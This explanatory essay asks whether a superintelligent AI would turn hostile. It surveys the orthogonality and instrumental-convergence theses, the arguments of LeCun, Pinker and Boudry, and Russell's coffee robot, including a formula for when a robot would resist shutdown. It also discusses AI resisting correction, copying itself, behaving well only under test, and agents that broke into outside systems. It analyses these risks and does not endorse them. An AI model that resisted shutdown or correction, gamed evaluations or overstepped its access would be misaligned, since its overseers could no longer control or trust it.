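# Would a superintelligent AI turn hostile? Instrumental goals, and what human restraint with nuclear weapons can show

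## What "hostile" and "necessarily" mean here

People new to the subject often ask whether an artificial intelligence much cleverer than any human would necessarily turn hostile. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them, at some stage, "to take control". Some researchers now expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone, while others find the arguments for this weak. A third response is that great power need not lead to attack, since humans have lived with nuclear weapons for some eighty years without destroying each other.

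The question can mean several things, and the answer can differ for each. "Hostile" could mean hateful, ambitious or merely careless. "Necessarily" could mean that the claim holds for every superintelligent AI, or it could loosely mean "probably". Many writers hold that such an AI would hate nobody but would still quite likely end humanity.

These machines are also less remote than they were. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that models trained for long-running work can solve hard, open-ended problems. It paused internal access to one of them after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In August, OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, and it paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI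 Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources for the view that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, including planning and strategy. AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go from scratch and in three days played it better than any human, but it was not a superintelligence because it could only play Go. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, business and war. The Go example comes from *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence.

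"Intelligence" has a narrow sense in this debate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A system that is intelligent in this sense is good at achieving its goals, whether or not they are worthwhile.

An agent is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and acts in the ways it expects to achieve those goals. Tarsney (2025) gives a similar definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and illustrates it with language models. A language model on its own is not much of an agent, but it can be combined with software that takes an objective from a user, has the model draw up a plan, carries the plan out and revises it as results come in. The combined system behaves like an agent. Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses the word more broadly,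 for anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats. Neither definition mentions consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the idea that an AI with the wrong goals would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final one. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to do it, but people do because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with things they care about. Much of the argument over AI concerns instrumental goals.

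An agent can compare means to a goal by their expected utility, which is the value of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities and added up. If a delivery robot takes the motorway, say it has a 70 per cent chance of arriving early (worth 10 to it) and a 30 per cent chance of arriving too late (worth 0). The expected utility of the motorway is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If the back road is certain to get the robot there at a time worth 6, a robot that maximises expected utility takes the motorway. The rule places no limit on what an agent values, so a robot with a completely different goal could follow it equally well. Tarsney bases a formal analysis on this rule and concedes that it is a substantive assumption about how agents reason. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that no physical system could carry out the full calculation,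 so real agents can at best approximate it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score, even if its designers didn't want that behaviour. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an artificial agent that scored higher the fewer dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.

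Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI has and those its makers or users want it to have. It comes in degrees, and some of them are harmless. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, so a perfectly aligned AI could serve a tyrant. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as a danger in its own right, because whoever controlled such a system could take control of everyone else. In that case the hostility would be the tyrant's, whereas the question here is whether an AI would act against people on its own account.

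### Four things people call hostility

Malice is wanting to harm others for its own sake. Someone who goes out of his way to step on ants because he hates them is malicious. Most films about robots depict this kind of hostility.

A drive to dominate is a final goal of having power over others. A ruler has this drive if he annexes a poor province that will cost him more than it yields because he enjoys being obeyed there, even if he wishes his new subjects no harm. Power can also be an instrumental goal, as when a manufacturer buys a supplier to be sure of getting parts. Most of the literature on AI is about power as an instrumental goal. Uuk and colleagues, for example, use "power-seeking" to mean an agent's tendency to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference because these things help with almost any objective. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very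 different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals.

Indifference means giving no weight to harm to others. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known example in an online question-and-answer session, which the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* reproduces. An engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants, but the project will still drown them if their anthill is in the valley to be flooded.

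A conflict of interests can set agents against each other even when they feel neither ill will nor indifference. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but if there is too little energy for both projects, the two are probably at odds, even if they are rather fond of each other.

These last two cases are easily confused, but they call for different remedies. The red person and the cube person can bargain because each has something the other needs and can cause trouble if he gets nothing. The engineer has no reason to bargain with the ants, who can neither help with the dam nor delay it. Anyone who expects humans and a superintelligence to settle their differences by trade or compromise is assuming that their relation would resemble that of the red person and the cube person.

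Ruling out some kinds of hostility doesn't rule out the others. Suppose someone shows that an AI would feel no malice and have no drive to dominate, because it has no evolutionary past of fighting over mates and territory. It could still harm people through indifference while pursuing some other goal, as people can drown ants without hating them.

Most of those who warn about AI already agree that the danger doesn't depend on malice. Hawking told the teacher that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a building site and writes that extinction "doesn't require any malice, resentment, or misunderstanding". Russell sees no need to suppose that a machine would become conscious and invent its own objectives; the dangerous objectives would be ones that people had given it and stated imperfectly. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions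 about AI risk into chains of reasoning, groups 14 chains from 12 speakers under misaligned superintelligence. They run from goals that are not aligned with human welfare, through self-preservation and the acquisition of resources, to the displacement of humanity, and none includes hatred as a step.

### The orthogonality thesis

This agreement rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

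Bostrom notes that a very simple system may be unable to hold very complicated goals, and that an intelligent mind that could modify itself and strongly wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle. It doesn't cover how hard a given combination of intelligence and goals is to build, or which combinations a given training method tends to produce.

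People usually cite the thesis as bad news, because it implies that intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. Even some who doubt the rest of the case accept this. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to a summary of the argument on Econlib (2016), agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The thesis also implies that intelligence alone would not make a machine cruel or ambitious. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* makes both points, stating that artificial agents would not automatically acquire "a lust for power", fairness or compassion. Someone who accepts the thesis and still expects harm therefore needs a further premise, either about what agents with all sorts of goals would do to achieve them or about the goals that training actually instils.

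### Every, most or some

Read strictly, "necessarily" means that every superintelligence would act against humans, whoever built it and whatever its goals. One possible exception is enough to refute this. If almost any final goal can be combined with great intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then the goal of human welfare can be too. Bostrom says that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. Even MIRI, one of the most pessimistic groups in the field, expects that AI could in principle be built without the defects it fears, though it sees no realistic hope of this in the near term.

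MIRI holds a weaker claim, that most superintelligences would act against humans unless something prevented it. Its statement that "the expected outcome is human extinction" is conditional on researchers building superintelligence with something like today's understanding and methods. The same condition applies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, although its title sounds like the strict claim. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome". Grace uses "likely" and "probably" in setting out the standard case before criticising it.

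Writers who make claims about "most" AIs or goals do not always say which population they mean. It could be most of the goals an agent might conceivably have, or most of the AIs that companies will train. Tarsney's formal version starts from an agent with randomly generated final goals, to represent complete ignorance about them. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so a result about random goals applies to real systems only with a further premise about training. Tarsney states the premise that the argument for danger relies on, which is that before deployment it is hard to be very confident that training has removed an unwanted tendency. Tarsney leaves open how far the argument can rely on this premise.

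The weakest claim is that some superintelligences might act against humans. A crucial premise in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's widely discussed argument comes close to this. In Thorstad's summary, the premise is that "some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways". Carlsmith needs a separate premise to get from there to the disempowerment of all humanity, and Thorstad challenges that step. Nearly everyone wants money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want to rule the world. So it matters how far an agent would go to gain power, as well as how many agents would seek it at all.

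Even the modest claim that "some might" would be alarming if companies built many such systems and a single failure could not be undone. It also fits the evidence better than either of the stronger claims. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and found loss of control "weakly plausible", a label for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the finding doesn't rule out worse behavior from more capable ones. Rose Hadshar similarly concluded in a 2023 review, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

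### The restraint argument

Since August 1945 no state has used a nuclear weapon in war, although several have had them and some have fought enemies that could not retaliate with one. The restraint argument is that this record shows agents with enormous destructive power can hold back from using it, and that a superintelligence would too.

The restraint argument compares the AI to a government that already has the bomb and decides whether to use it. A separate question, easily confused with this one, is whether humans will refrain from building superintelligence, as MIRI wants them to. In that question the AI corresponds to the bomb, and governments and companies decide whether to make it. How well humans restrain themselves from building superintelligence would not show how an AI would behave once it had power of its own.

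The nuclear record is a plain counterexample to the claim that every powerful agent attacks whoever is weaker, but hardly anyone defends that claim. The record also counts against the claim that most superintelligences would do harm unless something prevented it, but only to the extent that what held humans back would also hold back an AI.

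## The view that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Several scientists think that people who fear a hostile AI are generalising from a single species. Humans are the cleverest animals and compete hard for power over one another, so it is easy to suppose that a cleverer machine would compete harder. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against this inference in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case in 2015. All three argue that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, meaning a desire for power for its own sake.

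### The argument from evolution

LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. This ability doesn't supply the goal. Animals got theirs from natural selection, because creatures with an urge to survive and reproduce left more descendants, until even the simplest animals had the urge as an instinct. Our own ancestors were primates, often violent ones, among whom intelligence helped an individual gain rank and rank helped it reproduce. Intelligence and the drive to dominate therefore evolved together in our lineage, but intelligence doesn't generate the drive "any more than horns do". A machine has no ancestors that fought over food or mates, so it starts with no survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

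If this is right, some intelligent animals should care little about rank. LeCun and Zador give two examples. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone, outside any hierarchy, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear ranking. The males of both species do fight over access to females.

Male orangutans fight more than females, and nobody thinks this is because they are cleverer, so something else must explain the difference. LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone. But male orangutans also fight without belonging to any hierarchy. Two animals have a reason to fight whenever they want something only one of them can have, however they live.

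LeCun and Zador add that among humans the people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us". While he worked at Meta, LeCun made the same point on social media, writing that the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, according to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. That is a fair point about companies, where everyone has roughly the same abilities. It applies less to an agent far more capable than everyone else, which might end up in charge without caring about rank.

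Pinker reaches the same conclusion from the theory of mind. His *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) opens with Thomas Hobbes's idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation, which a physical device can carry out. Calculation does not in itself involve wanting to rule. People who imagine robots deposing their masters therefore "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I.*, 2017). Pinker suggested that AI might as easily develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or dominate civilisation. He traced history's megalomaniacs and psychopathic killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate" (quoted in the introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*).

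Some writers go further and deny that machines want anything. The psychologist Roy Baumeister, in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015), wrote that a computer is not alive and so does not care whether it survives. The biologist Mark Pagel, in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015), held that only things that want to stay alive or reproduce have self-interest, and that computers don't mind being switched off. This was a reasonable description of a desktop computer in 2015, but it fits badly with an agent that works for hours towards an objective and tries another way when the first one fails. Such an agent may feel nothing, but for predicting what it will do, it has a goal. LeCun and Zador have a stronger argument, since they allow that machines have goals and deny only that the goals would include domination.

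### Breeding and blind selection

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes the evolution argument's assumption that AI systems don't go through natural selection. Corporations and militaries compete to build AI systems, and the successful systems survive in the market while the rest disappear. Hendrycks expects this pressure to make the surviving systems selfish and power-seeking, as it did with animals.

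The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes up the objection in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a summary of a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich, which also appears on Human Progress as *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* Boudry agrees that natural selection can operate on software, or on anything else that varies and is copied, but he thinks domestic animals are a better comparison. For thousands of years people have decided which dogs breed and have refused to breed from dogs that bit them, and most dogs are now friendly. An animal is domestic if humans control its reproduction, and by this test AI is domestic too, because people decide which models to develop and release. Companies also want polite, harmless products, and they hurry to fix a chatbot that is not.

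Boudry accepts that aggressive AI is possible. He describes a thought experiment from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army fills a walled jungle with millions of robots and lets only the winners of their battles reproduce. Boudry thinks this would breed the creatures people fear. He also concedes that domestication has never fully removed an animal's instinct for self-preservation, and that cattle still fight when someone tries to kill them. He thinks AI developers should aim higher and build systems with no such instinct at all.

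The comparison with dogs supports the optimists less than it first seems to. Boudry quotes a passage in which Darwin contrasts breeders with nature and observes that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder who wants gentle dogs keeps the ones that act gently. This works well enough because a dog can't work out that it is being judged and hide its aggression until later, but a superintelligence could. If developers keep the systems that behave well in tests, they will keep both the well-disposed ones and any that behave well only because they are being tested.

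### What LeCun and Pinker say now

Neither man has changed his mind about motives. At a conference in India in February 2026, LeCun said that superintelligence will certainly come, but that large language models are a dead end for reaching it. When asked whether it might dominate the world, he said that people want to dominate because they are "social animals who crave prestige", and that machines would want to only if humans hardwired the desire into them. "Of course, we won't do that," he said, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026).

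LeCun now puts more weight on engineering. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no worries about this or similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and blamed the badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current systems are not clever enough to control humanity. He also argued that, with proper standards, AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft.

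These claims differ from the one LeCun made with Zador in 2019, that a machine would have no motive to harm us. His reassurance in 2026 is largely that competent engineers can contain it. He can consistently believe both. But if agents with no drive to dominate broke into another company's systems while doing as they were told, then lacking that drive isn't enough to make an agent safe, and its safety also depends on the sandbox.

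Pinker restated his position in an exchange with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker accepted that AI has real dangers but called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". One of his four arguments was that intelligence is not a quantity that can simply keep increasing. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replied that the case for danger does not depend on a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will eventually surpass humans. He added that the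 models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either.

Alexander has the stronger case in this exchange, because Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome simple errors of reasoning, and they did. But the exchange is about how capable AI will become, and Pinker could be completely wrong about that and still be right that capability brings no wish to rule.

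### Would a superintelligence see what is right?

The evolution argument implies only that a superintelligence would lack the wish to dominate. Some optimists go further and claim that it would be good, because a sufficiently clever mind would work out how it ought to act and then act that way. The idea dates back to Plato, whose Socrates maintained that nobody knowingly does wrong.

The argument that greater intelligence would make an AI moral needs two premises. The first is that there are moral facts that an intelligent mind would discover, much as it would discover facts about prime numbers. The second is that knowing those facts would motivate the AI strongly enough to override its other aims. Neither premise is eccentric. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. The respondents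 split almost evenly on whether making a moral judgement necessarily involves being motivated by it.

If there are moral facts, Alexander's observation that models improve at everything together gives some reason to think a superintelligence would be better than humans at ethics too. It could spot inconsistencies in a moral theory and foresee the consequences of a policy. The premise about motivation is harder to defend. A psychopath may be able to say quite accurately which acts are wrong without caring. Philosophers who think moral knowledge always motivates usually reply that he doesn't really understand the word "wrong". But if so, real understanding requires something the psychopath lacks despite his intelligence, and a superintelligence might lack it too.

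In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen starts from a point that pessimists accept, that nobody can fully write down a complicated goal such as human welfare. An AI with such a goal would have to learn it, and so would have to reason about what its goal really is. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for coherence, adjusting its various aims until they fit together. Its current aims would also need to fit with those of its later selves, which may have changed a good deal. A superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp line divides one agent's goals from another's. Its search for coherence could then extend to the goals of other agents, including humans, and taking everyone's goals into account is a large part of what people mean by ethics.

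Petersen says only that this could happen. His account explains how reflection might change what an AI pursues without the influence of any external moral fact. The weakest step in his argument is the one from the AI's later selves to other people. An AI may have good reason to cooperate with its own future versions, which will carry on its projects, but no comparable reason to take on the projects of strangers. Even with a blurred boundary between selves, its future versions are closer to it than strangers are.

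Even a superintelligence that found the moral truth and obeyed it might harm humans. If the right thing to do were to create as much happiness as possible, it might conclude that other beings could be far happier than people on the same resources, and replace us. Moral insight is therefore reassuring only if the correct morality strongly protects existing humans. Many moral theories do, but we would have to assume that one of them is correct.

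### Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is the main obstacle to the ambitious view. Before arguing for the thesis, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* criticises the habit of picturing all minds as more or less human. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the comedian, seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical in structure, and they are close neighbours among all the minds that could exist. Our sense of what a clever mind would naturally want comes from a tiny sample of those minds.

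Bostrom then considers the objection that a very intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, for instance about what is good, and that these beliefs would motivate it to act. David Hume held that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, the objection fails, but Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on a disputed theory, so he gives three ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have a desire strong enough to override the motivation those beliefs produce. It might be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and it could still be very good at steering the world towards some outcome.

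Much of this argument depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill in achieving goals. Derek Parfit argued that some preferences are irrational in themselves. His example was a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Bostrom grants that the man is irrational, but the man may still be excellent at planning, and if he were a superintelligence his plans would work. Other people would have reason to fear such an agent because of its competence, whether or not it was fully rational.

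This defence is strong support for a claim about what is possible. It is hard to see what would stop someone from connecting a system that can work out which plan would produce the most paperclips to a machine that carries out the plan. But the thesis only claims that such a system is possible, and critics have complained that people rely on it too heavily. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, recalls having argued that the thesis "held no weight", at a time when it seemed to be one of the main motives for predictions of doom. The thesis is still enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must be good.

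### Two notions of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that the narrow definition makes the orthogonality thesis plausible, but argue that the definition creates a problem elsewhere in the case for AI being dangerous. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), they reconstruct the standard version of that case from two premises, the orthogonality thesis and what they call the singularity claim. The singularity claim is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it.

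Müller and Cannon hold that the singularity claim requires general intelligence, the kind humans have, which lets an agent deal with any sort of problem. Humans can ask whether what they are doing is worth doing, so a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence could too. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the means to a given end without questioning the end. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, nothing follows from combining them. If it means the same in both, Müller and Cannon say, at least one premise is false, because an agent with general intelligence could reconsider a foolish goal, and an agent with only instrumental intelligence would not surpass humans in everything.

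In 2021, after an early version of the paper appeared, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the standard argument holds despite the distinction. The best reason for thinking so is that an agent can consider a goal without giving it up. A superintelligence whose final goal is to make paperclips could read all of moral philosophy, understand why people find its goal absurd, and ask whether it should adopt a different one. It would have to answer by some standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Adopting a different goal would mean fewer of them, so it would keep its goal. It would then have done all the reflecting that Müller and Cannon ask for and still be as dangerous as before.

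An agent that could outdo humans at science, persuasion and military strategy would be a threat even if it never considered whether its aims were worthwhile. Müller and Cannon allow that a badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage. They deny that superintelligence would be to blame, but the damage would be just as serious whether or not the AI counted as superintelligent.

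Their objection is stronger against agents with untidy goals. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has one precise aim that never changes, so it can settle any question about that aim by counting paperclips. People have many vague, conflicting aims, and they sometimes change what they care about by thinking. If training produces AI systems that are more like people in this respect, reflection could change their goals considerably, as Petersen hopes. The change might not be for the better, since people have reasoned their way into cruel ideologies as well as out of them.

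### What the evolution argument leaves open

LeCun, Zador and Pinker argue that the human drive to dominate came from evolution, which machines never went through. This rules the drive out in machines only if nothing else can cause it. Someone who has never smoked can still get lung cancer from asbestos. The argument does succeed against the film plot in which a computer wants to rule because it has become clever, and it leaves anyone who expects a machine to love power to explain where that love would come from. It doesn't address harm done by an agent that has no love of power.

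Boudry mentions what Russell calls the gorilla problem, that gorillas are much stronger than humans yet live at our mercy. Boudry answers that humans and gorillas are both products of natural selection, while an AI is not. But humans never evolved an instinct to outrank gorillas. They cut down forests for timber and farmland, and gorillas happen to live there.

Pinker (2026) ridicules a scenario with the same structure. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills the remaining humans with biological weapons. Pinker may be right that this is far-fetched, but Consensus-1 kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its building, so the story is not about alpha males. Whether ordinary goals would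 lead an AI to go this far is a separate question, which LeCun and Zador went on to debate with Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2019.

The evolution argument also leaves open whether training could create drives. LeCun says that machines will want domination only if people hardwire it into them, but apes became ambitious without anyone designing them that way, because ambition helped them leave more offspring. Reinforcement learning similarly favours whatever behaviour earns a high score. If gaining access to more computers or avoiding interruption raised the score on thousands of different tasks, training might produce a system that seeks those things even when they serve no further purpose. No engineer would have intended this, just as no engineer told the watering agent to put a bucket over its head. Language models could also pick up human drives without an evolutionary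 history, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people scheming for power.

MIRI thinks something like this is very likely, and one of its main claims is that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals. The written description of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Spencer Greenberg's podcast episode with MIRI's Nate Soares, refers to "alien drives" that emerge from training in systems that are grown rather than crafted. LeCun would rather stop growing AI and instead build it around explicit objectives, with guardrails in the design, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. His assurance that nobody will hardwire a wish for domination is much more comforting about systems of that kind, whose builders would at least know what they had written into them, than about today's language models, whose goals nobody writes down.

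## The view that an indifferent AI could do harm in pursuit of its goals

An AI could also seek power as an instrumental goal, even if evolution, training or an engineer had not given it ambitions. People who expect harm from an indifferent AI mostly rely on this idea, which they usually trace to two papers, one by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and one by Bostrom.

### Omohundro's chess robot

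Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. In a 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he used the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting anyone who tried to unplug it, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

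A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that this reasoning was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, although some adults in his own audiences had stood up and screamed at him.

Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allows that designers could counteract them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge of the kind a person might resist by willpower. He lists five goals under his thesis of instrumental convergence: surviving, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own mind, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

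### Why unrelated goals lead to the same means

Suppose one AI's goal is to play chess and another's is to cure malaria. Both can continue their work tomorrow only if they are still running, so both have a reason to survive. Bostrom notes that this applies only to goals that extend into the future. An agent also doesn't need to preserve any particular body. Software can copy itself, and losing one copy may not matter if another will carry on the work.

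Both machines also have a reason to keep their current goals, just as the paperclip maximiser would refuse to exchange its goal for another. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot resists someone who tries to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom thinks this reason is even more basic than survival, because a copy with the same goals could pursue them just as well as the original, while an original that survived with new goals might work against the old ones.

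An agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. If nobody trusts it, it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others inspect the change, so that they will do business with it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another example, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, to deter attackers. People sometimes knowingly change their goals too. Bostrom mentions those who don't especially like children but decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

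Self-improvement helps the chess robot in every future game and the malaria machine in every future experiment. Omohundro doubted that barriers would prevent it. A machine with an aversion to editing its own code, for example, might build another machine to run the improved version. He also expected self-improving agents to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, spending money on each leg without ending up better off.

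Bostrom is more cautious about this. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them all, and thinking uses resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom expects an agent to have the strongest reason to improve itself if it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the whole future.

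Resources and technology would also be useful to both machines. With more computers, one could examine more chess moves and the other could test more drugs in simulation. Bostrom argues that resources could be worth collecting even for an agent that cares only about what happens on one planet, because it could use matter from elsewhere to defend that planet and to calculate how best to use it. But his argument is about a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can gather resources easily. If there are other agents of similar power, he says, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands.

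Other reasons can outweigh these. Researchers have tried to make the thesis more precise by proving theorems about power-seeking, but Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much the theorems prove.

### The coffee robot

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell wrote that a robot built to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

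The strength of the robot's incentive to resist being switched off depends on five quantities. Let V be the value it places on delivering the coffee, q the chance that someone will switch it off first, and e the effort needed to prevent that. Let h be the penalty, if any, that its designers have given it for harming a person. Let r be the chance that people defeat the robot because it resists, in which case it delivers nothing.

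If the robot does not resist, its expected utility is (1 − q)V. If it resists, its expected utility is (1 − r)V − e − h. Resisting is better only if

(q − r)V > e + h.

The left side is what the robot gains by making delivery more likely, and the right side is what it pays.

If V = 1, q = 0.01 and e = 0.001, with no penalty and no risk of defeat, the robot gains 0.01 by resisting and loses 0.001. It therefore resists, even though there was only a 1 per cent chance that anyone would switch it off. A penalty of h = 0.1 raises the loss to 0.101, about ten times the gain, so the robot leaves the person alone.

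If the robot has a much more important errand, with V = 1,000, and everything else stays the same, the gain rises to 10 and the robot resists again. Its designers would need a penalty of at least 9.999 to stop it. A penalty that works when the robot is fetching coffee may therefore fail when the same robot is doing something it values more.

### What LeCun and Russell disagreed about

In September 2019 LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed. Russell replied with a version of the coffee example, a toy problem in which the robot's only reward comes from coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He said the best solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched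 off.

In this problem e, h and r are all zero, so the robot does better by resisting whenever q is above zero. Russell is right about that, and right that the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to resist. The dispute was about whether real machines would face a problem like this one.

LeCun gave five reasons for thinking they would not. One was that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has nothing left to protect, so people can turn it off. In the formula, V drops to zero on delivery. This is reassuring about tasks that end, but not about what the robot might do before it delivers the coffee. If the robot's job is to keep an office supplied with coffee, V never reaches zero.

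LeCun also said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. A safeguard of this kind is a penalty, h, which can work only if it is large enough for the most valuable task the machine will ever have and covers everything people would object to. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to write down, and that companies had strong incentives to sell their systems before finishing the list.

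If the designers missed something, LeCun expected them to add new terms to the objective later. People correct ordinary software this way, but the chess robot had a reason to resist such changes. If a correction would stop the coffee robot from delivering the coffee, the chance of a correction is part of q, and the robot has the same reason to prevent it as to prevent a shutdown. MIRI makes this point about AI in general and concludes that developers could not always rely on improving a system gradually. LeCun's proposal can still work if the machine has a strong enough penalty for resisting correction, but the designers would have to get that penalty right before the machine became able to resist.

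His other two replies concern r, the chance of defeat. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, he said, just as a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than it is. People could also build a second machine specially to neutralise the first, and he thought the specialist would win every time if it had similar computing power.

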